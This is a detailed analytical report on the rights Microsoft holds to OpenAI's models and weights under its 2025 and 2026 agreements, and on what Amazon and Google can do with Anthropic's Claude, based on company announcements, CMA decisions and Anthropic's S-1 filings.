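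The announcement also uses different words for what sounds like one event. Microsoft's research rights and its share of revenue end when the panel "verifies" AGI, while the thresholds on Microsoft's own models apply "prior to AGI being declared". Read literally, this wording means OpenAI would free Microsoft from the thresholds by declaring AGI, even if the panel then disagreed. The difference may just be loose drafting in a summary, but the same wording in a contract could easily lead to a dispute.

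### Microsoft's own models

In *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) report that the old agreement barred Microsoft from doing its own AGI research and capped the size of the models it could train by limiting computing power. Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, told them this was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) also reports a contractual ban on pursuing AGI, and adds that Microsoft had been developing smaller language models and systems for images and voice. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes a narrower ban, on developing AGI with OpenAI's research. Suleyman's account of a cap on model size suggests that the restrictions went further.

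The October 2025 agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other companies. Nine days after the announcement, Suleyman launched a team to work towards superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. He told Axios that the team would need "a good year or two" before it produced frontier models.

The agreement still restricted models that Microsoft built with OpenAI's IP. If Microsoft used that IP to develop AGI before anyone had declared AGI, the models would be "subject to compute thresholds", where compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. The companies did not explain what would happen at a threshold. It was most likely a ceiling, like the cap it replaced, but Microsoft could also have been allowed to exceed it with OpenAI's consent.

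The companies gave no figures, saying only that the thresholds were significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models. The Decoder calls the thresholds strict, which seems wrong for 2025, though they could have become strict quite soon. Nadella said on the podcast that Microsoft had until then increased its training capacity for OpenAI's models tenfold every 18 months. At that pace, the largest training runs would reach a threshold ten times the 2025 level in 18 months and one a hundred times higher than in 2025 in three years.

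Microsoft could avoid the thresholds by not using OpenAI's IP, but the companies did not say how Microsoft would prove that it hadn't used it. A Microsoft researcher who has studied OpenAI's methods can't easily forget them, and a model trained on text that GPT wrote has learned something from GPT. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the podcast, suggested to Nadella that Microsoft could in theory copy OpenAI's code base or distil its models, which means training a new model on their answers. Nadella didn't dispute that Microsoft had these rights, but said he did not want to use computing power to duplicate GPT. He said Microsoft would build its products on the GPT models while its own team did separate research.

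This separation makes commercial sense and would also help Microsoft show that its own models were free of OpenAI's IP. Suleyman called the arrangement "a best-of-both environment". OpenAI's weights would be useful to Microsoft until 2032, and Microsoft would be increasingly able to do without them afterwards.

### What each side gave up

Microsoft supported OpenAI's restructuring, which it could have blocked. According to Ford and Ghaffary, it had been the biggest holdout among OpenAI's investors. After backing OpenAI with some $13.75 billion, Microsoft ended up with about 27% of the new company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion.

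Microsoft's earlier stake was 32.5%, and SiliconANGLE says the company accepted the reduction in exchange for better terms on the technology. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the companies calculated the 32.5% without the effect of OpenAI's recent funding rounds. At least part of the fall therefore came from new investors buying in.

Microsoft also lost its right of first refusal, which had entitled it to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity before OpenAI could turn to anyone else. Most of the cloud exclusivity that Fortune reported Microsoft had given up was already gone before the agreement. Microsoft's annual report for the 2025 financial year, quoted in the newsletter Deep Quarry, still described OpenAI's API as exclusive to Azure but listed only a right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing capacity. The analyst Zeus Kerravala told Nolan that Microsoft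 had been struggling to meet OpenAI's demand for computing and had exchanged its privileged position for long-term rights to the technology. Nadella gave a similar account on the podcast, saying he did not want Microsoft to become "a hoster for one company".

OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services, but the companies did not state over what period. Microsoft would therefore remain one of OpenAI's main hosts, though OpenAI was free to place its models with others. Those other hosts had no comparable licence, so OpenAI had a clear reason to hide its weights from them, whether or not it also hid them from Microsoft.

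In return for the extended licence and the new panel, OpenAI got its restructuring, the funding that depended on it, and full control of its consumer hardware. Anurag Rana, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, told Ford and Ghaffary that the most important part of the deal was Microsoft's right to models and products through 2032.

### What the companies left out

In announcing the agreement, the companies referred only to Microsoft's "IP rights" and mentioned no duty on OpenAI to deliver its model weights. Press accounts generally refer instead to Microsoft's "access" to OpenAI's technology.

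Microsoft probably did receive usable copies, at least of released models. OpenAI had given it a copy of GPT-3 years before. Listing weights and inference code separately would also be odd if Microsoft could only send requests to a service that OpenAI controlled. The best evidence is Nadella's statement that Microsoft planned to add its own data to the GPT models through fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and through "mid-training runs", which continue a model's training on large amounts of new material. A customer can fine-tune a model through the developer's own service without receiving the weights, but mid-training a model that way is much harder to imagine. Nadella also said that Microsoft could use and build on the models "with full flexibility". His statements don't prove that OpenAI had handed over the files, because he was describing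 plans and had an interest in sounding confident.

The timing of any delivery is unknown too. OpenAI might have had to supply the weights when training ended, when it released the model, or only when Microsoft asked. It is also unclear which version Microsoft could demand. A developer usually has both a raw model from the main training run and the finished product, and the raw model is often more useful to a company that wants to adapt it.

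The form of delivery matters most for confidential computing. OpenAI could have sent Microsoft the weights in an ordinary readable file, or in an encrypted file with a key that only protected machines could obtain. With the encrypted file, Microsoft could run and even fine-tune the model but couldn't copy the weights. Either might satisfy a right to "model weights", depending on the contract. The announcement therefore doesn't show that Microsoft was entitled to see the weights, although Nadella's "full flexibility" sounds more like the readable file.

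The companies also said nothing about security, including where Microsoft had to keep the weights, which employees or contractors could access them, whether OpenAI could inspect the arrangements, and whether Microsoft had to report a theft. They mentioned "appropriate safety guardrails" only for post-AGI models and did not explain what the guardrails were or who would enforce them.

The companies did not say whether, after the licence ends in 2032, Microsoft could keep using OpenAI models it had trained further or would have to delete them along with any copies of the originals. Such models would still consist largely of weights that OpenAI's training produced.

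## What has changed since then, and where do Microsoft's rights stand now?

On 27 April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had amended their October 2025 agreement. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud company, and its payments to Microsoft no longer depend on whether it reaches AGI.

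### The deal with Amazon

The pressure for a new agreement came from OpenAI's deal with Amazon. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Amazon, already a large investor in Anthropic, said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of computing capacity on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. AWS also became the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents. By the end of July Amazon had invested the full sum and held roughly 5% of OpenAI, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which cites the Financial Times.

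Under the October terms, OpenAI's API was largely reserved for Azure. A company that bought AI agents from Amazon would presumably send requests to OpenAI's models, which looks a lot like using the API.

On 27 February, the day OpenAI announced its new funding, OpenAI and Microsoft published a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026). They said that the October terms all stood, including Microsoft's exclusive licence, the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it. They added that their agreements had always anticipated partnerships like the one with Amazon, and that Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue had always included revenue from such partnerships.

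They also said the Amazon deal would leave Azure as the only cloud for "stateless" APIs, which keep no memory between requests. Any such requests from a joint project with Amazon would run on Azure. Frontier would stay on Azure too, even though AWS distributed it. Amazon could therefore sell a product whose models ran on Microsoft's machines without needing its own copy of the weights. However, OpenAI cannot run a model on Amazon's Trainium chips without putting the weights there.

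The October announcement had referred to "API products" without the word "stateless". Adding that word seems to allow services that remember earlier steps, as agents usually must, to run outside Azure. The distinction would have been hard to enforce, because an agent's memory can sit in one company's cloud while each of its calls to the model goes to another's. The companies did not explain which of the two would determine whether a service counted as stateless.

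The arrangement lasted two months. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, relaying a report in The Information, says Microsoft worried that OpenAI's plan to sell on AWS could breach the Azure contract, and that Altman and Nadella negotiated the changes personally. Foley writes that Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the deal but did not take legal action. These accounts fit poorly with the companies' public position that they had foreseen such deals all along. The April amendment makes the press account more believable, since the companies would have had little reason to rewrite the disputed term so soon if both had been satisfied with it.

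Both companies had other reasons to loosen the partnership. According to Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins*, OpenAI was reportedly considering a stock market listing, and investors would want it to depend less on one partner and have clearer financial obligations. Analysts at the investment bank Evercore ISI noted Microsoft's growing interest in offering models from several developers.

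### The April terms beside October's

The companies announced the amendment in five bullet points. The contract is still secret.

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including post-AGI models | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of the licence | Exclusive until AGI | Non-exclusive |
| Where OpenAI may sell | API on Azure only, with an exception for US national security; other products on any cloud | Everything on any cloud, but products ship first on Azure |
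| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Reportedly 20% of revenue, until a panel verifies AGI | Same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap, whatever OpenAI's technical progress |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | Reportedly 20% of revenue from selling OpenAI's models on Azure | None |
| Research IP | Until a panel verifies AGI, or the end of 2030 if sooner | Not mentioned |
| Weights, architecture, inference and fine-tuning code | Microsoft keeps its rights | Not mentioned separately |
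| Compute thresholds on AGI built with OpenAI's IP | Apply until someone declares AGI | Not mentioned |
| Safety guardrails | Required for post-AGI models, but not described | Not mentioned |
| Delivery of the weights | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Microsoft gave up less time than the table suggests. On its earnings call the day after the October announcement, Microsoft told investors that its revenue share, its exclusive IP rights and Azure's exclusivity over the API would continue "until AGI or through 2030". The joint announcement had given no such date for the exclusivity. If Microsoft meant whichever came first, it gave up at most four years and eight months of exclusivity in April, and less if AGI arrives before the end of 2030.

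The 2030 date also helps explain the payment terms. If a panel had verified AGI at the start of 2028, OpenAI's obligation to pay Microsoft would have ended then under the October terms. Under the April terms, it would continue for three more years unless the payments reached the cap first. Microsoft no longer has to worry that a declaration of AGI will end the payments, and OpenAI knows the most it can owe. The companies have not disclosed the cap, so outsiders can't tell which got the better deal.

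Azure's remaining privilege is that OpenAI's products will ship there first unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support the capabilities they need. Read literally, OpenAI may launch elsewhere first only if Microsoft both lacks a capability and declines to add it. Foley paraphrases the condition as Microsoft being unable or unwilling, which would let OpenAI launch elsewhere first more often. Either way, Microsoft will normally have a hosted copy of each new model by the time it goes on sale. The companies did not say how long the head start lasts.

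### What Microsoft lost with exclusivity

OpenAI had promised not to give anyone else the same permission as Microsoft. The April amendment ended that exclusivity, but nothing in the announcement narrows Microsoft's own permission.

Suppose Microsoft had adapted a GPT model to work inside Excel in March 2026. If its licence allowed that in March, the loss of exclusivity would not forbid it in May. Microsoft could keep running the adapted model and selling it to customers until the end of 2032 without new permission from OpenAI. But OpenAI could now let Google adapt the same model for its own spreadsheet, which might reduce Microsoft's earnings from its version.

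In one respect the licence became more valuable, because Microsoft no longer shares what it earns from selling OpenAI's models on Azure. Microsoft also profits when OpenAI sells through Microsoft's competitors, because it owns part of OpenAI and receives a share of its revenue.

The amendment allows OpenAI to do two separate things. It can sell its models on other companies' clouds, if the host has suitable machines. It can also license the models to other companies for use in their own businesses, as it did with Microsoft. Amazon's Bedrock service now offers GPT models, so OpenAI has already done the first. Amazon must have some permission to resell access, but the announced terms of its investment include no right to hold the weights or build on them. Microsoft is still the only cloud company with a publicly announced right of that kind.

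### What the April announcement leaves open

Most commentators concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied. Willison inferred this from the phrase "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", adding "as far as I can tell", and The Verge and Foley read it the same way. In the announcement, however, the phrase applies only to OpenAI's payments. AGI also no longer affects exclusivity, because the exclusivity has already ended. The October terms had already extended Microsoft's licence to post-AGI models, so The Decoder is wrong to present the licence through 2032 as a replacement for rights that would have expired at AGI.

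Several October terms depended on AGI in other ways, and their status is unknown because the companies didn't mention them in April. An amendment usually leaves the terms it doesn't change in force, which suggests these survive. But a short public summary may not list every change, and some of the October terms make little sense without a way of deciding when AGI has arrived.

It is unclear from the published wording whether Microsoft still has rights to research IP, the confidential methods behind OpenAI's models, or when any such rights would end. If the expert panel still exists for this one purpose, the rights could end when it verifies AGI. If the companies abolished the panel and changed nothing else, the rights would presumably run to the end of 2030. Microsoft might also have given them up in April, since the announcement refers only to a licence "for models and products". The same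 uncertainty applies to models that OpenAI builds for internal use, which the October announcement gave as an example of research IP.

The compute thresholds were to apply until someone declared AGI. If the companies removed the procedure for declaring AGI but kept the thresholds, Microsoft could be bound by them for as long as it uses OpenAI's IP. Its negotiators would surely have noticed, so the contract probably addresses this, perhaps by dropping the thresholds or giving them a fixed end date.

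Without an agreed test for AGI, it is also unclear which models would count as post-AGI and fall under the safety guardrails. A new test may have replaced the old one, or the requirement may now cover all models or none.

The April text doesn't mention the weights or their delivery. The inference from October that Microsoft may use them still holds but is no stronger.

### Filings and reports since April

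Three months later, Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for the year to June, confirmed the outline of its rights. It states that Microsoft holds rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, "including models and infrastructure, for integration into our products". The April announcement covered only models and products, so the mention of infrastructure suggests that Microsoft kept its October rights to OpenAI's data-centre technology. But Microsoft used nearly the same words in January 2025 and may have carried them over.

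A July report of a new deal between Microsoft and OpenAI probably describes the one they made in April. On 28 July, the day before Microsoft reported its annual results, Malik (2026) wrote in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* that the companies had revised their partnership "again". But Microsoft had already lost its exclusivity in April, and every term in the article matches April's: the non-exclusive licence through 2032, the freedom to use any cloud, and the capped payments through 2030. Malik also says that Microsoft's shares fell in early trading after the announcement, yet the article appeared at 5:59 pm in Pakistan, half an hour before the New York market opened for regular trading.

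The annual report also supports this. In it, Microsoft says it extended the partnership in October 2025 and April 2026, and mentions nothing in July. The article is almost certainly a late retelling of the April news. As of early December 2026, no later amendment is publicly known, though the companies could have changed minor terms without announcing it.

### OpenAI's models beside Microsoft's own

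Microsoft now has a growing family of in-house models called MAI. It presented seven of them at its 2026 Build developer conference, including its first reasoning model and systems for images, voice and transcription (Stan, 2026, *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*). *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) attributes Microsoft's freedom to compete to a newly rewritten contract, but that freedom came from the October 2025 agreement, as Stan reports.

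Microsoft has started to use its own MAI models in some places where it previously used OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Stan, relaying a Bloomberg report from July, says it does so where its models are cheaper or where customers need their data to stay in a particular country. It was testing a transcription model in Teams and Copilot and introducing an image model in Bing and PowerPoint, which are fairly narrow uses. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models still handled most of Copilot's traffic.

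Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026) describes Microsoft's strategy as a mix of in-house and third-party models. Microsoft still relies on OpenAI, even for internal work. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming* reports that a Microsoft executive told staff in the summer to use OpenAI's model by default.

Microsoft says in its annual report that its research and product development do not materially depend on any single licence. This reads like standard wording, but it may well be true, since Microsoft has its own models and access to Claude. In the same report, Microsoft warns investors that losing access to partners' technology could make its AI products less competitive. Both statements can be true, because without OpenAI's models Microsoft could continue its research even if Copilot got worse.

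Microsoft also needs OpenAI as a customer. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, puts Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI at $24.1 billion for the year to June 2026, most of its AI business. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports another $10 billion in the following quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue. So even as Microsoft shifts some of the work in its products to MAI models, it has a strong financial reason to avoid a dispute with OpenAI over how it uses the licence.

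## What rights do Amazon and Google have to Anthropic's models?

Amazon has a licence to use Anthropic's models in its own services, and Google sells the models through its cloud. Anthropic runs its models on both companies' machines, but neither company has announced a right to hold the weights for its own purposes. The licences are secret, and the best evidence about them comes from a British merger inquiry and the documents that Anthropic filed before its stock market listing in November 2026.

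### Amazon's licence

Amazon invested $1.25 billion in Anthropic in September 2023 and another $2.75 billion in March 2024. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined whether the partnership amounted to a merger and set out its main terms in a short decision in September 2024, *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC*.

According to the CMA, Anthropic made a long-term commitment to provide its models on Amazon Bedrock and also licensed them to Amazon "for use in Amazon services". The CMA lists the two separately, so the licence probably covers products other than Bedrock, such as a shopping assistant that uses Claude to answer questions. Neither arrangement is exclusive, so Anthropic could offer Google the same terms. At the time, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology was still exclusive.

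The CMA's summary of the contract gave no end date for the licence and did not mention fine-tuning, copying or weights. Its wording could mean that Amazon may keep a copy of a model, like Microsoft's copy of GPT-3, or only that Amazon may send requests to a hosted model.

*Anthropic's Antitrust Advantage*, an early 2024 article in The Information, supports the narrower reading. It cited two people familiar with the agreement as saying that Google and Amazon "do not get access to its model weights". A third person said Microsoft had access to the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4. All three sources are unnamed, and the article appeared before Amazon's March 2024 payment and the much larger investments that followed, so Amazon may have negotiated more rights since.

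Amazon was already offering Claude on Bedrock and so had a hosted copy. The sources that discussed its "access" most likely meant that it had no licensed copy to use as it liked.

### Consultation and first notice

Amazon's investment also gave it a limited say in Anthropic's affairs. The CMA reports that Amazon has a right to be consulted on significant business issues, and to advise and address Anthropic about them. Anthropic must also notify Amazon first of any potential change of control and give it a certain period to make a counteroffer.

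These rights are weaker than the veto over major decisions that Microsoft got at OpenAI in 2019. Amazon can argue against a plan, but nothing in the CMA's description lets it block one. Being notified first could still matter a good deal for access to the models, because a buyer of Anthropic would own the weights and could decide whether Amazon kept its licence once existing contracts ended. If Google had tried to buy Anthropic in 2024, Amazon would have had a chance to bid before its main cloud rival took control of Claude. It is unknown whether Amazon kept the consultation and notification rights after Anthropic's listing.

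The CMA considered but did not decide whether all this amounted to material influence, which it later found Microsoft had over OpenAI. The partnership was too small to review because Anthropic's British turnover did not exceed £70 million and the two companies together did not account for a quarter of any British market. Anthropic has since grown, and its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). If only 1% of that came from Britain, its British revenue for the half-year would be about $163 million, so a new deal of the same kind would probably be large enough for the CMA to examine.

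### What is known of Google's rights

The CMA closed its inquiry into Google's partnership with Anthropic on 19 November 2024, deciding that the partnership did not qualify for investigation under merger law (*Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry*, 2024). Outsiders can infer very little about Google's licence from this decision, because the merger rules concern control and the size of the business, and a company can have a broad licence to a developer's models without any control over the developer.

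Google must have some permission to resell Claude, since it offers the model on its cloud. That permission cannot be exclusive, because Amazon and Microsoft sell the same models. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that all three companies also buy Anthropic's models for their own use or products.

It is unclear whether Google has a standing licence like Amazon's or buys Claude as other customers do. If Google and Anthropic fell out, a licensee could insist on using the model until the licence ended, while an ordinary customer would depend on whatever notice period its service contract contained. Google probably needs a guaranteed supply of Claude less than most companies do, because it has its own Gemini models.

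### Shares without votes

Since 2024 both companies have invested far more. By the end of June 2026, Amazon had put $18 billion into Anthropic, made up of $8 billion in convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) and $10 billion in non-voting preferred stock, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting preferred stock under an agreement signed in March 2026.

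The terms of these investments became public in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files in the United States before it sells shares to the public. The filing, dated 26 October, describes Class N shares, which are held mostly by Anthropic's "strategic business partners". These shares earn the same as ordinary shares but carry no vote, except where the law requires one. They generally become voting shares if a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon could therefore sell its stake to investors who would then vote, but could not vote the shares itself. Anthropic kept these terms in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November.

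Even with votes, Amazon and Google would have little control over Anthropic. A trust with no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the board, and a single share owned by the co-founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A cloud company could not force the board to hand over Anthropic's model weights, so it would have to obtain them by contract.

The agreements also limit Amazon's ownership to 12% and Google's to 14.99%. Amazon has reached its limit. Zinner reports that $6.2 billion of its older, interest-free notes did not convert into shares because converting them would have taken Amazon above 12%. The notes are worth more than that sum because they convert at prices set when Anthropic was much smaller. According to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Amazon valued its notes at $146.2 billion and its preferred stock at $92.5 billion at the end of September.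 Notes that had not become shares therefore made up about 61% of the value of Amazon's investment.

Each investor can waive its own limit, so the caps give Anthropic little protection. They may be more useful to Amazon and Google, which can cite them when a competition authority asks how much of Anthropic they own. Without votes, however, a larger stake would mainly bring a larger share of the profits.

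Amazon's stake in Anthropic also gives it a reason to protect Anthropic's secrets. Its notes and shares were worth a combined $238.7 billion, more than twice the $110 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend with it, and a leak of Claude's weights could destroy part of that value. However, Amazon also builds competing models, and an employee who copied the weights for a rival would not care about the value of Amazon's investment.

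### Money with conditions

Zinner reports that Google agreed to provide up to $20 billion more through December 2030 if Anthropic meets revenue targets and certain conditions under its computing agreements with third parties. Google can defer funding tied to the targets. Anthropic has historically exceeded the targets and had drawn none of the money by the end of June. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, puts the amount Google can tie to revenue targets at $30 billion. The two figures may cover different parts of Google's commitment.

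Google also had an option to buy up to $10 billion of Class N stock at the public offering price, which would reduce the remaining financing by up to the same amount. Google had not exercised the option as of 10 November, according to Anthropic's filing as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google's $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026).

Amazon offered up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Amazon can choose whether Anthropic repays the old notes in cash at maturity or by having the debt deducted from what Amazon owes it under certain commercial agreements. The second option shows that Amazon also pays Anthropic, which fits Zinner's description of Amazon as a buyer of Claude.

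The conditions that Zinner and Rijo describe concern revenue, chips and computing capacity, not access to Claude. Missing a target would therefore cost Anthropic money but would not give Google or Amazon further rights to its models.

In return, Anthropic has made long-term commitments to its cloud hosts. The figures below come from the amended filing of 2 November, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

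| Host | Minimum Anthropic must spend | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 |

Anthropic's minimum payment to Google was $114.5 billion in the October filing. Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity, and can cancel only if the host seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the breach. It can also cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. Google is to supply part of a further purchase of TPUs, its own AI chips, for 2028 to 2031. Anthropic estimates that purchase at $125 billion to $150 billion and did not include it in the minimum.

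These commitments are purchases of computing and grant no rights to Claude, but they make it expensive for Anthropic to leave a host it no longer trusts. Anthropic could move its models off Google's machines in 2028, but it would still owe Google the rest of the minimum.

Anthropic also depends on the same companies for sales. EconoTimes reports that cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Amazon or Google could use that dependence to ask for wider rights when contracts come up for renewal. But Anthropic can use the competition among its three hosts when it bargains, which OpenAI could not do when it gave Microsoft its exclusive licence.

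### What Anthropic filed and what it withheld

Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to its S-1. According to Rijo, they include company charters, an investors' rights agreement, and five financing agreements with AWS, Google and the chip company Broadcom. Another fourteen contracts cover matters such as staff shares, office leases, bank credit and a lease of AI chips.

Large parts of the commercial agreements are redacted. American securities rules let a company remove information from a contract if the company treats it as private or confidential and it is not material, meaning that a reasonable investor would not need it. Anthropic removed the price of the chips, the revenue targets it must meet to receive Google's funding, the amounts of capacity tied to Amazon's funding, and several of the prices at which notes convert into shares.

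The most important gap for the models is that Rijo's description of the exhibits includes no licence for Claude and no hosting agreement with a cloud company. If Amazon's licence is in a contract that Anthropic did not file, there is no blacked-out paragraph to show that terms were withheld, and outsiders cannot tell whether the contract mentions weights. One of the financing agreements could also refer to the licence in a passage that Anthropic removed.

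The disclosure rules give some reason to doubt that a redacted passage contains a broad right to the weights. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic, and an investor would surely want to know if a competitor could take a copy of Claude, so it would be hard to call such a clause immaterial. But the company and its lawyers first decide what is material, and they might not consider a narrower right important enough to disclose. Anthropic might, for example, have promised Amazon a copy of the weights only if Anthropic went bankrupt, though whether any such clause exists is unknown.

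Anthropic's sections on principal holders and related persons, where investors usually look for a company's dealings with its largest owners, also leave out Amazon and Google. Cape Fear Advisors points out that Anthropic defines both groups by their voting shares, and Amazon and Google hold non-voting stock. Their relationships with Anthropic are still among the largest in the document. Their own filings add little. Amazon names Anthropic in its latest quarterly report, but Alphabet, Google's parent company, refers only to "a private company".

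### Who runs the copies of Claude

Anthropic's models are on its cloud partners' machines in two settings. Anthropic rents capacity to train new models and run its own service, and it also supplies Claude for the cloud companies to sell through their services.

Anthropic's prospectus describes its rented computing capacity as "a single, fungible pool from multiple strategic partners", according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). The pool includes Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and chips from NVIDIA and AMD. To move work freely between these chips, Anthropic needs copies of the same model in several companies' data centres.

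Anthropic has a looser relationship with some of the companies that own those data centres. It agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, which makes the rival Grok models, under agreements that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027. SpaceXAI has no publicly known licence to Claude and appears to be only a hosting partner.

The machines that Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google probably also hold the weights of models it has not released. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models in the first half of 2026, about four times what it spent on serving customers. Amazon says that its agreement with Anthropic, for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, is meant for both training and running Anthropic's models. A licence to use Anthropic's models in Amazon's products would presumably give Amazon no rights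 to an unreleased model until it launches.

Amazon controls the copy of Claude that runs on Bedrock. AWS copies the model into one of its own deployment accounts, which Anthropic's staff cannot log in to. AWS has not said whether Amazon could read the weights there.

It is less clear who operates the copies of Claude offered through Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Foundry, a catalogue of models on Azure. A cloud company can sell a model that runs on another company's machines, as Amazon was to do with OpenAI's Frontier platform.

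Anthropic may at first have served some of Foundry's customers from machines outside Azure, since Microsoft was already selling Claude in October 2026 and the period for Anthropic's minimum spending on Azure only began in November. This is weak evidence, because a customer can start using a cloud well before its minimum spending period begins. Microsoft may equally have hosted Claude all along.

The way the partners sell Claude also leaves open who operates it. Rijo quotes Anthropic as saying it will "establish direct contractual relationships with our customers while paying a fee" to each cloud company. A business that finds Claude through Google would thus become Anthropic's customer, and Google would earn a commission. Google needs permission to advertise Claude, and perhaps to host it, under this arrangement. It would need further permission to build Claude into its own products.

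### Using a model without holding it

Suppose Amazon wants its shopping app to answer customers' questions with Claude. The app sends the question to Bedrock, Claude produces an answer on a server, and the app displays it. The programmers who build the app need a network address, a password and permission to use the answers commercially. They don't need the file with Claude's weights, and they don't need to know where it is stored.

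If Amazon had a right to hold Claude's weights, it could run and retrain Claude without Anthropic's help and study it to improve its own models. Anthropic sells only access to Claude, so it can charge for each request, replace old models with new ones, and cut off users who break the rules.

Amazon has permission to use Claude and also operates a copy of it, but it does not necessarily have the right to use that copy however it likes. Anthropic may have supplied the copy only so that AWS could serve Bedrock's customers, and may have limited Amazon's own products to sending requests like any other customer. Under such terms, an engineer who moved the model's weights from the deployment account to Amazon's AI research group would break the contract, even though the weights would never leave the company. The exact terms are unknown, but The Information's report that Amazon does not get the weights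 makes sense only if the contract restricts Amazon's use of its copy in some similar way.

"For use in Amazon services" could also be read the opposite way, to cover a service that has to run where Bedrock is not available, such as in a warehouse with a poor internet connection. Amazon would then need a copy of the model there, and the licence might allow it. Anthropic could still require that copy to run on protected machines, as Google does for Gemini at Cirrascale.

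Microsoft's assistant Copilot uses models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, but Microsoft's publicly known rights to those models differ. If OpenAI refused to supply its models, Microsoft could rely on a licence that runs through 2032 and, according to the October 2025 announcement, includes rights to the weights. If Anthropic refused, Microsoft would have no publicly known right to run Claude itself.

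### The partnerships side by side

| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | About 27% after the October 2025 restructuring | Non-voting stock, limited to 12% unless Amazon waives the limit, and convertible notes | Non-voting stock, limited to 14.99% unless Google waives the limit |
| Licence | OpenAI's models and products | Use in Amazon's services, as of 2024, and sale on Bedrock | Sale on Google Cloud; terms for Google's own products unclear |
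| Exclusivity | Exclusive until April 2026, non-exclusive since | Non-exclusive | Non-exclusive, since Amazon and Microsoft also sell Claude |
| Disclosed right to the weights | Yes, in October 2025; not mentioned separately in April 2026 | None publicly known; two unnamed people said in early 2024 that Amazon did not get them | None publicly known; the same two people said this of Google |
| End of the licence | 2032 | Unknown | Unknown |

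Amazon appears to have obtained much narrower rights to Anthropic's models than Microsoft obtained to OpenAI's, even though Amazon invested more ($18 billion, compared with about $13.75 billion). The size of the investments therefore does not explain the differences, and timing probably matters more. Microsoft made its first deal when OpenAI had few other ways to pay for computing, whereas Amazon and Google were bidding for Anthropic's business at the same time, so neither could demand rights that the other was willing to do without.

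The licences have unknown end dates and may expire before or after Anthropic's commitments to buy computing, which run until 2033 with Google and 2036 with Amazon. If Amazon's licence expired in 2030, for example, Amazon would have to remove Claude from its own services or negotiate a new licence, while Anthropic would continue running Claude in Amazon's data centres until 2036.

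## What can a partner obtain besides the weights?

A cloud partner can learn much of what makes a model valuable without inspecting its weights. The partner's engineers may work with the developer's, its chip designers need to know how the model runs, and its products collect the model's outputs.

The best evidence on this comes from *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over their partnership agreements, including side letters, and internal papers on their reasons for making the agreements. The FTC can issue these compulsory orders without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The companies provided material until September 2024.

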